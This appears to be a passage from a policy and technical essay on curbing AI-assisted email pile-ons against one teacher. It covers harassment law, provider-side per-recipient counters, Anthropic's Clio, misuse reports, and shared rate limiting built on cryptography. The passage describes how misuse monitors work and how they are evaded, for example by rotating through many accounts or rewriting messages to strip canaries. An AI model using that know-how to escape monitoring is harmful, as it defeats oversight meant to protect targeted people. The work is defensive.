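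In the first French situation, the article refers to instigation by one of the people involved. An organiser who gives people a template and tells them to have their assistants send it may well be instigating the messages. But if a provider's assistants suggest writing to the teacher and 1,200 users agree, it isn't obvious that the provider counts as one of the people involved, particularly if no employee chose the target.

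Under English law, the provider may be more likely to be liable than its users. In the Law Commission's example, someone who helps three people draft messages becomes responsible for all of them. In the teacher's case, the largest provider helps 1,200 people draft their emails. If a court attributed all 1,200 to the provider, they would form a very long course of conduct. It would be hard to defend that many emails from one sender to a teacher in one day as normal correspondence, even if each was polite.

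There are strong objections to this argument. Supplying a general tool may not count as aiding each message, any more than running an email service does. The offence requires that the person knew or ought to have known that the conduct amounted to harassment, and the provider may not have counted the emails. Even so, section 7(3A) refers to what was reasonably foreseeable when the help was given. A provider that detected the wave and kept drafting emails for it would have a weaker defence than one that had no way of knowing, which gives providers a reason not to check for such waves.

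### Does a warning create the guilty knowledge?

The proposal that assistants warn their users about a possible pile-on has the same difficulty. Someone who writes without knowing about other messages doesn't commit the French offence under the second situation. But if an assistant tells a user that the recipient has received thousands of hostile messages today, and the user then sends another, the user knows about the others. The assistant's log may also record when the warning appeared, which would supply the evidence that the Crown Prosecution Service thought would be hard to find.

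Besides knowledge, the offence requires that the messages have the aim or effect of worsening the victim's living conditions and damaging her health. The article doesn't expressly require insults or threats, so in theory a flood of polite emails might qualify if it made the teacher ill. But the senders convicted in the cases above had posted abuse, threats or degrading falsehoods, and the court in the Djigo case distinguished opinion from violent or threatening language. A warned user who sends a civil objection is therefore probably safe, though the wording of the article leaves some doubt.

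The warning matters much more when the message is abusive, and it seems fair in that case. A user who learns that someone is being flooded with abuse commits no offence if they decide not to send the message, but if they decide to add to the abuse, they have made the choice for which the court punished Berdah's harassers.

A warning's legal effect also depends on what it says. "She may be getting many similar messages" gives the user reason to suspect a pile-on, while "she has had 2,000 abusive messages since this morning" comes close to proof. A provider worried about its users' liability might therefore choose vague warnings, which are also the easiest to ignore. The warning's timing matters too. If the father first learns about the wave an hour after sending his complaint, he sent it without knowing about the wave.

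A warning would matter less under English law. The Law Commission first proposed that its general offence should cover people who were aware that they risked causing harm. Under that version, a warned user would have needed a reasonable excuse. The Commission later decided to require intention. A court may infer intention when someone foresees a result as virtually certain, but even a user who knows about the other 2,999 emails could argue that one more civil message was not virtually certain to cause serious distress.

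A warning about harassment law may harm the father most, because it might persuade him to drop a real complaint. An assistant could tell him about the other emails and explain that a polite complaint about his own daughter is very different from the messages that courts have punished. It shouldn't promise him that he faces no legal risk, particularly in France, where the offence can depend on the effect of messages he didn't write.

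## What can one provider detect and limit among its own users?

Amina's assistant has a record of only one email to the teacher, but her provider, the largest of the five, has a record of 1,200 because all its assistants send mail through its systems. The smallest provider has a record of 150. The indistinguishability argument therefore doesn't apply to a provider, which can easily tell a day with one such email from a day with 1,200.

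### Counting the people who write to one recipient

No provider seems to have published a description of a per-recipient counter, but its parts are simple:

1. **Identify the recipient.** An assistant that sends an email has to supply the address separately from the text, so the software can match addresses without interpreting the message. It should treat variants of an address as one. If it can't link the teacher's work address to her private one, she has two separate allowances.
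2. **Count distinct users in a sliding window.** The count is the number of different users whose assistants have written to her in the past 24 hours. A colleague who emails her 40 times counts once. If the count restarted at midnight instead, a full day's allowance could arrive just before midnight and another just after.
3. **Compare the count with her normal traffic.** This baseline might be the median number of the provider's users who wrote to her per day over the past 60 days.
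4. **Delay, warn or stop.** Once the count reaches a threshold, the provider can hold further emails in a queue, tell users that many others have written, or refuse to send.

Suppose the threshold is 20 users a day. If requests arrive evenly over the day, the largest provider, with 1,200 requests, reaches the threshold after 24 minutes, and the smallest, with 150, reaches it after more than three hours. Each provider updates its own count before the next email is sent, so it avoids the lag that makes public reply counts unreliable.

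If the largest provider queues the other 1,180 emails and releases 20 a day, the last one arrives two months after the post. Some users may cancel theirs before then. The provider could also warn Amina that others have definitely written, which her assistant alone could only guess from a template. Refusal protects the teacher most, but it also does the most harm if the provider has misread the situation.

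Even a provider that refuses to send more emails can block only those from its own users. If the largest provider sends 20 emails and blocks the rest, the teacher still gets 1,820 that day. If only the smallest provider does this, she gets 2,870. If all five do it separately, she gets 100, which is twice her limit. To reduce that number reliably, the providers would need to keep a shared count.

### A shop and a teacher need different thresholds

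No single threshold works for both the teacher and a busy shop. The shop's support address might receive 5,000 emails a day, 2,000 of them through the largest provider. A threshold of 20 would interrupt the shop's customers within a quarter of an hour, every day. Avoiding that would require a threshold above 2,000, which the 1,200 emails to the teacher would not reach.

The provider could instead set a threshold θ for each recipient from her baseline b:

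θ = max(20, 3b)

If two of the provider's users normally write to the teacher each day, her threshold is 20. The shop's threshold is 6,000. Without the minimum of 20, tripling a very small baseline would give a very small threshold, and the first email to someone who usually hears from nobody would trigger the counter.

Using a median also keeps a one-day wave of emails from weakening the teacher's protection against the next wave. With an average, one day of 1,200 emails would raise her baseline from two to about 22 and her threshold from 20 to 66. The median would stay at two, though a campaign that lasted more than 30 days would raise it too.

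A baseline measures what someone usually receives, which may be far more than she can cope with. An MP who gets messages from 300 of the provider's users every day would have a threshold of 900, so this rule gives the least protection to people who are always under attack. A new address has no baseline, and if the provider treats it like a private person's address, messages to a flood-relief helpline that opened that morning will be delayed.

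Small providers also see less of the crowd, so the same threshold alerts them later. If the crowd divides among providers as in the example, 20 users at the largest provider imply about 50 senders in all, which is the number the teacher can handle. At the smallest, 20 users imply about 400. To react as early as the largest provider, the smallest would have to act at two or three users, and that many people often write to the same person by coincidence. If a recipient hears from one of its users every four days on average, and the users write independently, three or more will write on the same day about once in 460 days. Across a million such recipients, that is about 2,200 false alarms a day.

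### What Anthropic's Clio can and cannot see

By 2024, Anthropic had a tool for finding patterns across users. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which an AI model summarises each conversation, software groups the summaries by meaning, and a model writes a title and description for each group. Analysts can browse thousands of groups without reading the conversations. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, Clio recovered the right category for 94%. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

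Several steps limit what the analysts see. The model leaves private details out of its summaries and descriptions, Clio drops groups that come from too few accounts or conversations, and a final check removes any group whose description still contains private information. Tamkin and colleagues audited a run on 5,000 conversations and found no private data in the groups that remained. But when Anthropic searches for abuse, it skips the minimum group size and the final check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace a group back to individual accounts.

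In one case, Clio grouped requests from many accounts for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated, concluded that the accounts were working together, and removed them. Platformer's *How Claude uses AI to identify new threats* quotes Miles McCain, one of Clio's developers: "Generating keywords for your blog? That's fine." He said the problem was doing it across large numbers of accounts. The emails to the teacher are also harmless one at a time, but the people sending them haven't coordinated, and Anthropic removed the keyword accounts for coordinated abuse.

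An ordinary Clio run might not single her out. It would probably group the 1,200 emails with complaints to other teachers, because its summaries omit her name. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that the privacy measures can hide groups of conversations about particular public figures or organisations. Small waves may disappear entirely because Clio drops small groups. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from Clio's output, gives fewer than 50 chats as an example of a group that would be dropped. If the smallest provider ran such a system on a tenth of its conversations, the sample would include about 15 of its 150 emails, too few to form a group.

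Anthropic's investigators have since used Clio with hierarchical summarisation, which condenses many summaries into an overview, and with classifiers that check users' requests and Claude's answers, according to *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025). In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) propose collecting evidence about each user across separate conversations, which would catch someone who spreads a harmful project over several weeks. It wouldn't catch the wave, because each of the 1,200 users accounts for only one email. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) consider periodic clustering like Clio's too slow and expensive for live traffic. They instead compare each new request with continuously updated groups of similar requests from other accounts, although the benefit shrinks as harmless traffic grows.

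All of these systems have to judge what people are trying to do. A per-recipient counter only has to match addresses, so it should take less computation and could act before an email is sent. But it can miss emails that a user drafts with the assistant and sends herself, because the provider may never see the address.

### Harassment in the providers' misuse reports

OpenAI and Anthropic regularly publish cases of misuse, and a few involve many accounts harassing one person. But the crowd is usually on social media, and the AI provider can see few of its members.

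OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes one ChatGPT account that OpenAI linked to someone associated with Chinese law enforcement. The user asked ChatGPT to polish progress reports on campaigns against critics of the Chinese government. In one campaign, according to the user, more than 50 fake accounts posted hostile comments about a pro-Taiwan X user, while the operators sent the target terrorist images and filed false complaints. The ChatGPT user also described filing thousands of complaints against the dissident Hui Bo. OpenAI couldn't verify the complaints, but it found that X had restricted his account. The related posts that OpenAI found online did not appear to come from its models. A counter at OpenAI would have recorded nothing, because the only user OpenAI could see was editing reports and didn't write to any of the targets.

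OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a case from June 2026 in which a group of ChatGPT accounts, probably from China, asked for short comments insulting the dissident Li Ying, to post at his team's X account. The models refused to write personal attacks. Counting the accounts that named the same target might have helped here, but OpenAI would have had to search the text of the prompts, and a rule on content already stopped the insults. OpenAI banned the accounts but did not explain how it first found them.

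Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a person or group that planned mass complaints and a bot campaign against journalists from the Uyghur diaspora. The report credits internal investigations or detection systems with finding most of the influence operations it covers, but gives few details. Providers also find misuse through tips from other companies. A warning from OpenAI led Anthropic to an account producing political tweets for Kenya in batches of 50, and OpenAI began one investigation after a lead from Meta.

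A counter has to distinguish people from accounts. The same Anthropic report describes a man in Bangladesh who rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news. If he had used them to write to the teacher, a counter that treated each account as a separate person would have recorded 29 users. His emails alone would have reached the threshold of 20 and held up everyone else's.

Providers have ways to link accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes connecting accounts to the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek through synchronised traffic, identical usage patterns and shared payment methods. The teacher's correspondents would show no such links, since they pay separately and write when they like.

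### A record of whom people write to

To count distinct users, the provider has to remember who wrote to whom for at least 24 hours. The baseline needs a longer history, but only of daily totals, so the provider could delete the names after a day and keep the totals for 60 days. Replacing each address with a code would also help if someone stole the records, but the provider could still work out the code for any address it wanted to look up.

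Many providers presumably store users' conversations already, but an index by recipient would make it much easier to find everyone who had written to a particular journalist, clinic or union organiser, and the police or a court could ask for the list. The index could also conflict with agreements not to retain some customers' data. Anthropic excludes certain organisations from Clio's safety searches because of such agreements, and a per-recipient counter would need a similar exception or a change to the agreements.

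Warnings also reveal information about the recipient, though vaguer ones reveal less. For example, a stalker who asks his assistant to write to his former partner could learn from the warning that many other people are contacting her.

### When the provider gets it wrong

Counting messages to one recipient can't distinguish a pile-on from many harmless events. Sixty of the provider's users might send condolences to a widow on the same day, or 90 might ask about a cheap flat. With a limit of 20 messages a day per recipient, the last condolences would arrive two days late, which hardly matters, but people whose messages about the flat were delayed might lose it.

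Anthropic's experience with classifiers suggests that such mistakes are hard to avoid even when software reads the content. Tamkin and colleagues found that the company's safety classifiers had wrongly flagged statistics for Dungeons & Dragons monsters and requests for help with CVs. Anthropic doesn't act automatically on Clio's groups alone, partly because doing so might punish innocent users. A live counter has to act before a person can review each case, so its automatic response should be mild and easy to reverse.

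The limit should also apply to the message, not the account. A Russian news report, *Пользователи ChatGPT жалуются на внезапные блокировки аккаунтов без предупреждения* (2026), describes ChatGPT users who lost access to their accounts, saved conversations and notes without warning in November 2026. Some were paying $200 a month, and one said that OpenAI had rejected an appeal in about a minute. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many of these bans were mistakes, but a similar ban for sending one civil email would be indefensible, because the sender broke no rule.

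The error rate also depends on what the provider counts. The monitors in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) flagged a large share of users whose harmful request the AI was about to decline anyway, so those alarms prevented nothing. A counter that included refused requests and abandoned drafts would make a similar mistake, so it should count only emails ready to send.

The provider could also exempt people who already correspond with the recipient from the queue, which each assistant can check in its user's mailbox. The father whose daughter failed the class has probably exchanged emails with the teacher before, so his complaint would skip the queue. Amina has never written to the teacher, so she would have to wait, as would a parent who had only spoken to the teacher in person.

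### Assistants that no provider runs

Anyone with a suitable computer can download an open-weight model, one whose developer has released it for others to run, and use it as an assistant. Its emails go straight from the user's machine to a mail service, and no AI provider counts them. If 300 of the 3,000 people did this, the teacher would get six times her daily limit even with all five providers blocking everything.

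Organised harassers may already run open models on their own systems. The user in OpenAI's February case claimed that teams in one Chinese province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 in this way, but OpenAI couldn't confirm it. People can also switch providers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), which introduces the report on that case, notes that attackers may use different models at different stages of their work.

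When another company builds an assistant on a provider's model, all of that company's users may reach the provider through a single customer account, so the provider could count 500 people writing to the teacher as one. The company could run its own counter, but it would cover only its own users.

Setting up a local model is more work than most people would do over a disagreement about homework. Strict limits would probably drive away determined harassers first, while most of the 1,200 mildly annoyed readers would accept a delay or forget about the email.

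## What would a limit shared by competing assistants require?

Separate limits at the five providers can still leave the teacher with more emails than she can handle. Under a shared rate limit, the providers would count their emails to her together and stop together. That requires seven things:

1. One identity for each recipient, so that emails to the teacher's work address, texts to her phone and messages to her social media accounts all count towards the same total.
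2. A joint count of what all the providers have sent her.
3. A ceiling and a time window, such as 50 messages in any 24 hours, which every provider applies in the same way.
4. Protection against Sybil attacks, because one person with many accounts could otherwise use up the whole ceiling.
5. Secrecy about who writes to whom, since a joint count could easily turn into a shared record of millions of people's correspondence.
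6. Enforcement against a provider that misreports its count or keeps sending.
7. Enough participation that emails from outside the scheme don't overwhelm her anyway.

Engineers can already limit network traffic jointly across many sites, and cryptographers have built systems that add up private data without exposing individual entries. Nobody seems to have combined these techniques into a limit on messages to one person. Neither standard identifiers for agents nor credentials that prove a user is a distinct human are in general use.

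### One person with several addresses

If the providers count each channel separately, a daily limit of 50 allows 50 emails, 50 texts and 50 direct messages. To prevent this, they need a directory that links the teacher's accounts. Such a directory would be dangerous, because someone who knew only her school email address might use it to find her mobile number.

The safest version is probably one that she joins voluntarily, listing the addresses she wants to protect. The providers would receive a code for each address, and all her codes would lead to one counter. As in a single provider's records, the codes would give only limited protection. The directory also has to be accurate, because if it merges two teachers with the same name, a wave against one blocks the other's mail.

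Providers have to count emails over the same period too. If one restarts its count at midnight in London and another at midnight in California, they will disagree about how many of the day's 50 emails are left. A limit of 50 a day also allows 18,250 emails a year, so the providers may want to add a longer-term limit with a lower daily average. The teacher knows how many emails she can handle, but most people will never choose a limit, so there has to be a default.

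### Splitting the ceiling or sharing the count

In the simplest design, each of k providers stops at a fixed number of emails, q, so the total is at most kq and the providers don't need a joint count. If each of the five providers stops at 50, the teacher can get up to 5 × 50 = 250 emails. In the example she gets all 250, because even the smallest provider has 150 users who want to write.

If each of the five providers stops at 10 emails, the teacher gets at most 50. But a campaign might spread entirely within one provider, perhaps because its organiser recommended that assistant. If nobody else writes to her, only 10 of the campaign's emails get through, although she could have read 50.

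*Cloud Control with Distributed Rate Limiting* (Raghavan, Vishwanath and colleagues, 2007) describes the same dilemma in network traffic. A company with ten hosting centres wants to hold a service to 100 megabits per second. A limit of 100 at every centre would allow a total of 1,000, while a limit of ten would let the service use its full allowance only when traffic divides evenly between them. The paper proposes that the centres' limiters regularly exchange estimates of demand and adjust.

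In one of their designs, each limiter drops data at random whenever total demand exceeds the limit, with probability

(demand − limit) / demand

For the teacher, this is (3,000 − 50) / 3,000, or 98.3%, so each email has a one-in-60 chance of getting through. The odds are the same as in the lottery that assistants could run separately, but no single assistant knows the number of senders, and here the shared estimate supplies it. On a quiet day, demand is below the limit and a lone sender's email always gets through. The estimate can lag, as a public reply count can, so some extra emails may get through before the first adjustment.

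Their other design divides the limit among sites in proportion to the number of active connections at each. In the teacher's case, the five providers would get average shares of 20, 12.5, 10, 5 and 2.5 emails, so every user would have the same chance. Raghavan and colleagues found that the design stayed close to a 50-megabit limit with as many as 490 limiters, so five providers should be manageable. In *Fully Decentralized Emulation of Best-Effort and Processor Sharing Queues*, Stanojević and Shorten later criticised the existing designs as heuristic and unpredictable, and proposed two alternatives that they could analyse mathematically. For competing providers, honesty may be a bigger problem than predictability. A company that runs all its own limiters can trust their estimates, but a rival could exaggerate its demand to get a larger share of the 50 emails.

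### Reporting every fifth email

The providers could instead report what they have sent. Suppose each reports after every fifth email to the teacher, and all of them stop at once when the reports add up to 30. The sixth report triggers the stop. The provider that made it has no unreported emails, because it has just reported its latest five. Each of the other four may have sent up to four emails since its last report. The total is therefore at most

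30 + (4 × 4) = 46

With k providers, a report after every b emails and a stop at S reported emails, the bound is

T ≤ S + (k − 1)(b − 1)

Stopping at 35 would raise it to 51, so 30 is the highest multiple of five that stays within the teacher's limit. A campaign within one provider can now send 30 emails instead of ten.

The reasoning comes from distributed threshold monitoring, where several sites each observe part of a stream of events and a coordinator has to detect when the total passes a threshold. In *Algorithms for Distributed Functional Monitoring*, Cormode, Muthukrishnan and Yi bound the total in each round of their method the same way, by adding what the sites have reported to the most that all the sites except the last one to report could have left unreported. Sites also report more often as the total approaches the threshold. With five providers and a threshold of 50, the formula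 happens to start at one report every five emails and then halves the interval after five reports.

*Continuous Distributed Monitoring* (2012), a set of slides on the same problem, describes a method that requires even fewer reports at the start. The total can't reach 50 until at least one of the five providers has sent ten emails, since five providers with nine each have sent only 45. So nobody reports until one provider reaches ten. The coordinator then collects all five counts. In the example, these would be about 10, 6, 5, 3 and 1, for a total of 25, which leaves 25 more. Each provider next reports after sending five more emails, and the process repeats until fewer than five remain, when the providers report every email. If everyone stops on time, the total is exactly 50. On most days, no provider reports anything about the teacher, which is also good for privacy.

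### What a delay does

These bounds assume that every provider stops immediately. Let λ be the number of emails that the providers together send her each minute, and let d be the number of minutes between the sixth report and the moment the last provider stops. The bound for the design with a report every fifth email becomes

T ≤ 46 + λd

If the 3,000 emails arrive evenly over a day, λ is about 2.1 per minute, so a ten-minute delay adds about 21 emails and the total can reach 67. If all 3,000 people write within an hour, λ is 50 per minute, and a one-minute delay raises the maximum to 96. The bound of 46 leaves room for four more emails, which allows a delay of just under two minutes in the first case and about five seconds in the second.

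According to Raghavan and colleagues, a distributed limiter cannot be both perfectly accurate and perfectly responsive, because messages between the sites take time. Their limiters have to forward or drop each packet immediately, but an email can wait a few seconds, so the providers could ask a coordinator for one of the day's 50 permits before sending each email. A slow connection would then delay emails rather than let extra ones through.

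Issuing permits in blocks of five would reduce the number of requests but waste some permits. If four providers each take a block but send only one email, 16 permits go unused, leaving only 30 emails for a campaign at the fifth provider instead of 46.

| Design | Most the teacher can get | Most from a campaign within one provider | Effect of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each provider stops at 50 | 250 | 50 | None |
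| Each provider stops at 10 | 50 | 10 | None |
| Report every fifth email, stop at 30 | 46 | 30 | More emails get through |
| Ask for a permit before each email | 50 | 50 | Emails wait |

Asking first is clearly the best of the four designs on these numbers. But its simplest form is the worst for privacy, because it reveals to the coordinator the recipient of every email that any assistant sends.

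### Counting without revealing correspondents

One way to add up private numbers is secret sharing, the method behind a system called Prio. Suppose a provider has sent the teacher 12 emails. It picks a random number below 1,000, say 417, and sends it to server A. It sends 595 to server B, because 417 + 595 = 1,012, which is 12 once the thousands are dropped. Neither server's operator can learn anything about the 12 from its number alone. The other providers split their counts of 7, 6, 3 and 2 in the same way. Each server adds up its numbers, and the two operators publish only the totals, say 372 and 658. These add up to 1,030, so the providers have sent her 30 emails between them.

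*Verifiable Distributed Aggregation Functions* (Cook, Patton and Schoppmann, 2026) specifies a version called Prio3. Each provider's count stays secret as long as at least one server follows the protocol. If both operators pool their numbers, they can recover every count, so two organisations with little reason to collude would be better operators than two of the AI providers. The servers can reject an invalid count, such as minus 500, but they can't detect a plausible false one, such as a report of three emails from a provider that has sent 12.

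This method requires the providers to know whose emails to count, but they can't know in advance who the next target will be. *Lightweight Techniques for Private Heavy Hitters* (Boneh, Boyle and colleagues, 2020) describes a system for this problem, called Poplar. Each client holds a private string of text, and two servers find every string that more than a chosen number of clients hold. Here, each email would produce one report containing the recipient's address, and the servers would find only the addresses with more reports than the threshold.

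The servers search for frequently reported addresses one binary digit at a time. Working only from secret shares, they count how many reported addresses start with 0 and how many with 1, and discard any beginning that has too few. They add another digit to the beginnings that remain and count again, until they have complete addresses. They normally discard an address with only three reports long before anyone could read it in full.

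Poplar also keeps the reports private if one of its two servers is honest. The operators learn slightly more than the final list, such as how many reports share a particular beginning, but not who submitted them. But a single dishonest server can corrupt the result. Boneh and colleagues consider this a minor problem because the organisations running such a system usually gain nothing from a wrong answer. That may not hold for a pile-on, since someone might bribe an operator to leave a target off the list.

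Speed is another obstacle. In a test of Poplar with 400,000 clients, two servers on opposite sides of the United States took 54 minutes to find the strings that more than 0.1% of clients held. In that time, an evenly spread wave would bring the teacher more than 110 emails. Catching the wave at 50 emails would also mean finding a string held by 0.0125% of the clients, an eighth of the share in the test. The servers' work grows in inverse proportion to that share, so finding her would take about eight times as much computation. More machines would shorten the time, because much of the work can run in parallel. With Poplar as tested, the providers could learn that a pile-on was under way, but not in time to stop it at the 50th email.

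A simpler protocol in the same work would suit recipients who sign up for protection. The servers hold a list of addresses, which they can keep hidden from clients, and count only the reports that match. This avoids the search and reveals only the counts. But the operators see the count for every listed person, even someone who gets only two emails that day.

The joint total itself can also reveal something about a correspondent. If a provider sends one email to a union organiser on Monday and learns that the day's joint total was two, it knows that someone using a rival assistant also wrote to him. The servers could prevent most such leaks by reporting only whether a total has passed 50.

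None of this is a finished internet standard. *Distributed Aggregation Protocol for Privacy Preserving Measurement* (Geoghegan, Patton and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol for running these systems between clients and two servers. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes such standards, is developing the protocol, and its 20th numbered draft came out on 21 October 2026. The working group had agreed on it but was still waiting for a write-up and further revisions, nearly three years after the target date for submitting it. The specification by Cook and colleagues, from the IETF's research counterpart, was at draft 22 in August. Developers can build from these drafts now, but the details may still change.

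### Credentials that run out

Another approach limits senders without identifying them. *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials Cryptography* (Yun, Wood and Faz-Hernandez, 2026) describes a credential, ARC, that its holder can present a fixed number of times. The service that checks it can tell whether it is valid but can't link its uses to each other or to when it was issued. If Amina had a credential that allowed one email a day to any given stranger, she couldn't exceed that limit by using three providers, and none of them would learn that she used the others.

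Like any cap on each sender, this would not limit the total number of messages. To do that, someone would have to issue only 50 permits a day for writing to the teacher. IRTF's *Anonymous Credit Tokens* (2026) describes single-use tokens that might serve as these permits. Spending a token reveals a unique number, called a nullifier, which exposes any attempt to reuse the token but doesn't identify the spender. The coordinator could then check a permit without knowing that it was Amina's. The issuer would still have to hand out the permits without finding out who had asked for them.

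These systems use cryptography to hide the link even from the issuer, so Amina doesn't have to trust two organisations not to collude, as she does with the private counts. But everyone has to trust the issuer to hand out the right number of tokens, since a careless or dishonest one could issue 500.

*Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials* (Faz Hernandez, Yun and Wood, 2026) sets out a method for issuing ARC credentials. The IETF working group stopped work on ARC on 22 July 2026 because it had been unable to develop an attractive version that would stay unlinkable against quantum computers. Without that protection, someone could store today's records and trace them once such computers exist. The draft expired on 3 September, and the group said it would focus on alternatives.

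Single-use tokens are one candidate. Schlesinger reported in *Anonymous Credit Tokens Privacy Pass Integration* that Cloudflare and Google were exploring deploying them to rate limit AI agents. *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Credit Tokens* (Meunier, 2026), a February draft that was due to expire in August, describes how a service would issue and redeem them. It isn't clear whether these tokens are among the alternatives the working group has in mind. They are designed for web services to control how much each client uses, so limiting what reaches a person's inbox would be a new application.

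### Fake people and untraceable agents

Fake accounts could use up the teacher's 50 places, just as they could fill a public reply count. Fixed quotas also encourage people to create fake providers, since three new ones with a quota of ten each would add 30 emails to her total. Under a joint count, a fake provider could make every real assistant stop writing to her by reporting 30 emails it never sent.

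Personhood credentials are a proposed defence against one person posing as several senders. An issuer, perhaps a government office, checks that someone is a real person who doesn't already have one of its credentials. That person can later prove to a website that they are a distinct person without revealing who they are. If every counted email required such a proof, an attacker's 50 accounts would count as one sender. But the 3,000 people who write to the teacher are all real and would all pass. The requirement would also exclude people who couldn't get a credential. And an attacker could still pose as several senders by collecting credentials from several issuers or buying other people's.

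Agent identifiers would label the assistant instead of the person. An email might carry a code that publicly names the provider but lets only the provider look up the user. When many people reach a provider through another company's app, identifiers would let the provider tell their assistants apart. Reid and colleagues include agent identity standards in the missing infrastructure that other controls depend on. Even with a standard, one person could run 50 agents with 50 valid identifiers.

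Identifiers also conflict with anonymity. IETF's *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026) proposes letting websites limit individual agents without identifying them, and uses ARC in its example implementation. It acknowledges that the method cannot support lists of banned agents or audits of an agent's actions, because both require knowing the agent's identity.

*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to trace an agent that carries no identifier. An authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, places a distinctive signal (a canary) in something the agent will read. It then asks AI companies to search their logs from around that time for the canary. The canary can be a made-up reference code. If the agent's operator might filter out codes, it can instead be a combination of traits in the text, such as a topic and a tone, that the agent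 needs in order to respond.

In tests on conversations, the search recovered every code when nobody tried to remove it. With combinations of five traits, it found 96.4% of marked conversations and wrongly matched 1.5% of unmarked ones, which would mean about 1,500 false matches among 100,000 other conversations. When an adversary who knew the full list of possible traits rewrote the messages to remove them, the search found only 19.2%. In a separate test with nine traits, the same kind of rewriting left 84.7% recoverable. It also removed more than a quarter of the names and numbers in the messages, which left the adversary's agent with less information.

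The teacher could use this method by setting up an automatic reply with a different code for each email. If the assistants read the replies, a search for the codes might show that 300 of her correspondents were really one account. But the search would come too late to limit the wave of emails, and searching for the other senders would identify people who had broken no rule. The method also requires the AI companies' cooperation, and it doesn't cover agents whose owners run the models themselves.

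### Holding competitors to an agreement

A provider that joins a shared limit has some reason to cheat, because users whose emails it refuses may switch to a rival. Suppose one of the five providers reports only five emails for every ten it sends. It could then send 60 emails while reporting 30. With 16 unreported emails from the other four providers, the teacher could receive up to 76 emails instead of 46.

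An auditor could expose this lie, which secret sharing can't do. The auditor would open a mailbox that nobody else knows about and have 20 test users ask the provider's assistants to write to it. If 20 emails arrive but the joint count shows 10, the provider is under-reporting. The members could then fine or expel it, although expelling it would also leave its emails uncounted.

Reid and colleagues warn that misaligned incentives cause new failures when several organisations work under agreed rules. Here the incentive to break the limit may be fairly weak, because most users will never try to write to someone in the middle of a pile-on, so a provider would lose few customers by keeping to it. There is also some precedent for rivals working together on rate limits. Schlesinger (2025) invited a web-standards group in December to discuss requirements that people from Chrome and Mozilla had jointly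 written for privacy-preserving rate limits in browsers. They had agreed on what the system should do but had not started building it.

Competition law complicates an agreement to turn customers away. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between companies that restrict competition, including by limiting output, but it exempts some agreements whose benefits consumers share. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The providers could argue that the limit protects recipients and treats every member alike. Their case would be weaker if they kept newcomers out, or if they gave each member a fixed share of the 50 emails, which might look like dividing up a market. Secret sharing would also help them, because it would hide each provider's traffic figures, which rivals could otherwise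 use to coordinate commercial decisions.

Privacy law also applies, because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation generally treats a personal email address and a record of who wrote to it as personal data. The providers would need a legal basis for the count, would have to tell people about it, and could collect no more than they needed. Splitting the data between two servers reduces the privacy risk but may not exempt the data from the regulation, since the operators could reconstruct it together. A law that required a shared limit would reduce the providers' legal risk under both sets of rules, as long as it also specified what they could record.

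### Assistants that don't take part

Suppose the four largest providers share a limit of 50 emails and the smallest stays out. The members send 50, the outsider sends 150, and the teacher gets 200. If the largest provider stays out instead, she gets 1,250. If u emails come from outside, the total is 50 + u. The members could lower their shared limit to compensate, but they don't know u, and if u is more than 50, even a limit of zero wouldn't keep the total to 50.

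Some of the people the members turn away will also go elsewhere. When all five providers take part, they refuse 2,950 emails. If 5% of the users they refused switched to an assistant outside the scheme, the teacher would get almost 150 more emails.

A limit that doesn't cover every assistant can still help her a great deal. If 300 of the 3,000 people ran their own models and the five providers limited their combined total to 50 emails, she would get 350 emails, 88% fewer than before. If she handled 50 a day, she could clear them in a week instead of two months.

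A scheme could therefore begin with the few companies that have the most users. Those companies could require any company that builds an assistant on their models to join, which would bring in many smaller assistants. They cannot require this of someone who runs an open-weight model at home, so only the teacher or the companies that deliver her messages could hold back emails from that person's assistant.

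## How could a limit tell harassment from a petition?

A shared limit of 50 emails a day would spare the teacher most of the 3,000 objections. The same limit for a legislator would hold back emails from 2,950 of 3,000 constituents who wanted her to vote against a bill. The count is the same in both cases, so the providers would need other information to treat them differently.

### Many people disagreeing with one person

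The campaign group Sex Matters argued to the Law Commission that a pile-on can be nothing more than many people disagreeing, and that encouraging one can simply mean quoting someone and criticising what they said. It also predicted that organisations and powerful people would use a new offence against their critics. ARTICLE 19, which campaigns for free expression, feared that people would avoid public arguments in case one minor comment counted towards someone's harassment.

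Refuge, a victims' group, told the Law Commission that pile-ons interfere with survivors' own freedom of expression. Stonewall, an LGBT+ rights charity, wrote that harassment, including pile-ons, drives many LGBT+ people away from online spaces. A limit might therefore protect more speech than it prevents if it keeps people in public debate who would otherwise leave.

Both sides were discussing a criminal offence. A limit is much milder, since nobody faces prosecution for the 51st email, and people whose emails don't get through can still criticise the teacher in public. It is also cruder, because it holds back insults and fair questions alike, whereas a court considers what someone wrote and why. The victims' groups were describing abuse, not civil messages.

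The free-speech objection is more serious for the legislator than for the teacher. People who dislike the teacher's views on homework lose little if they have to argue with one another instead of with her. Constituents write to a legislator because she has a vote, and a social media post she never sees is a poor substitute.

### Criteria for legitimate mass contact

Four criteria might help separate a petition from a pile-on. The table applies them to four cases of 3,000 emails each: objections to the teacher, constituents' requests to a legislator's office, customers' complaints to a company's support address, and demands that a school dismiss an employee for something she posted in her own time.

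| Criterion | Teacher | Legislator | Company | School told to dismiss someone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the recipient a private person? | Mostly | No | No | No |
| Does the channel exist to receive such messages from the public? | No | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| Can the recipient grant what the message asks? | Sometimes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
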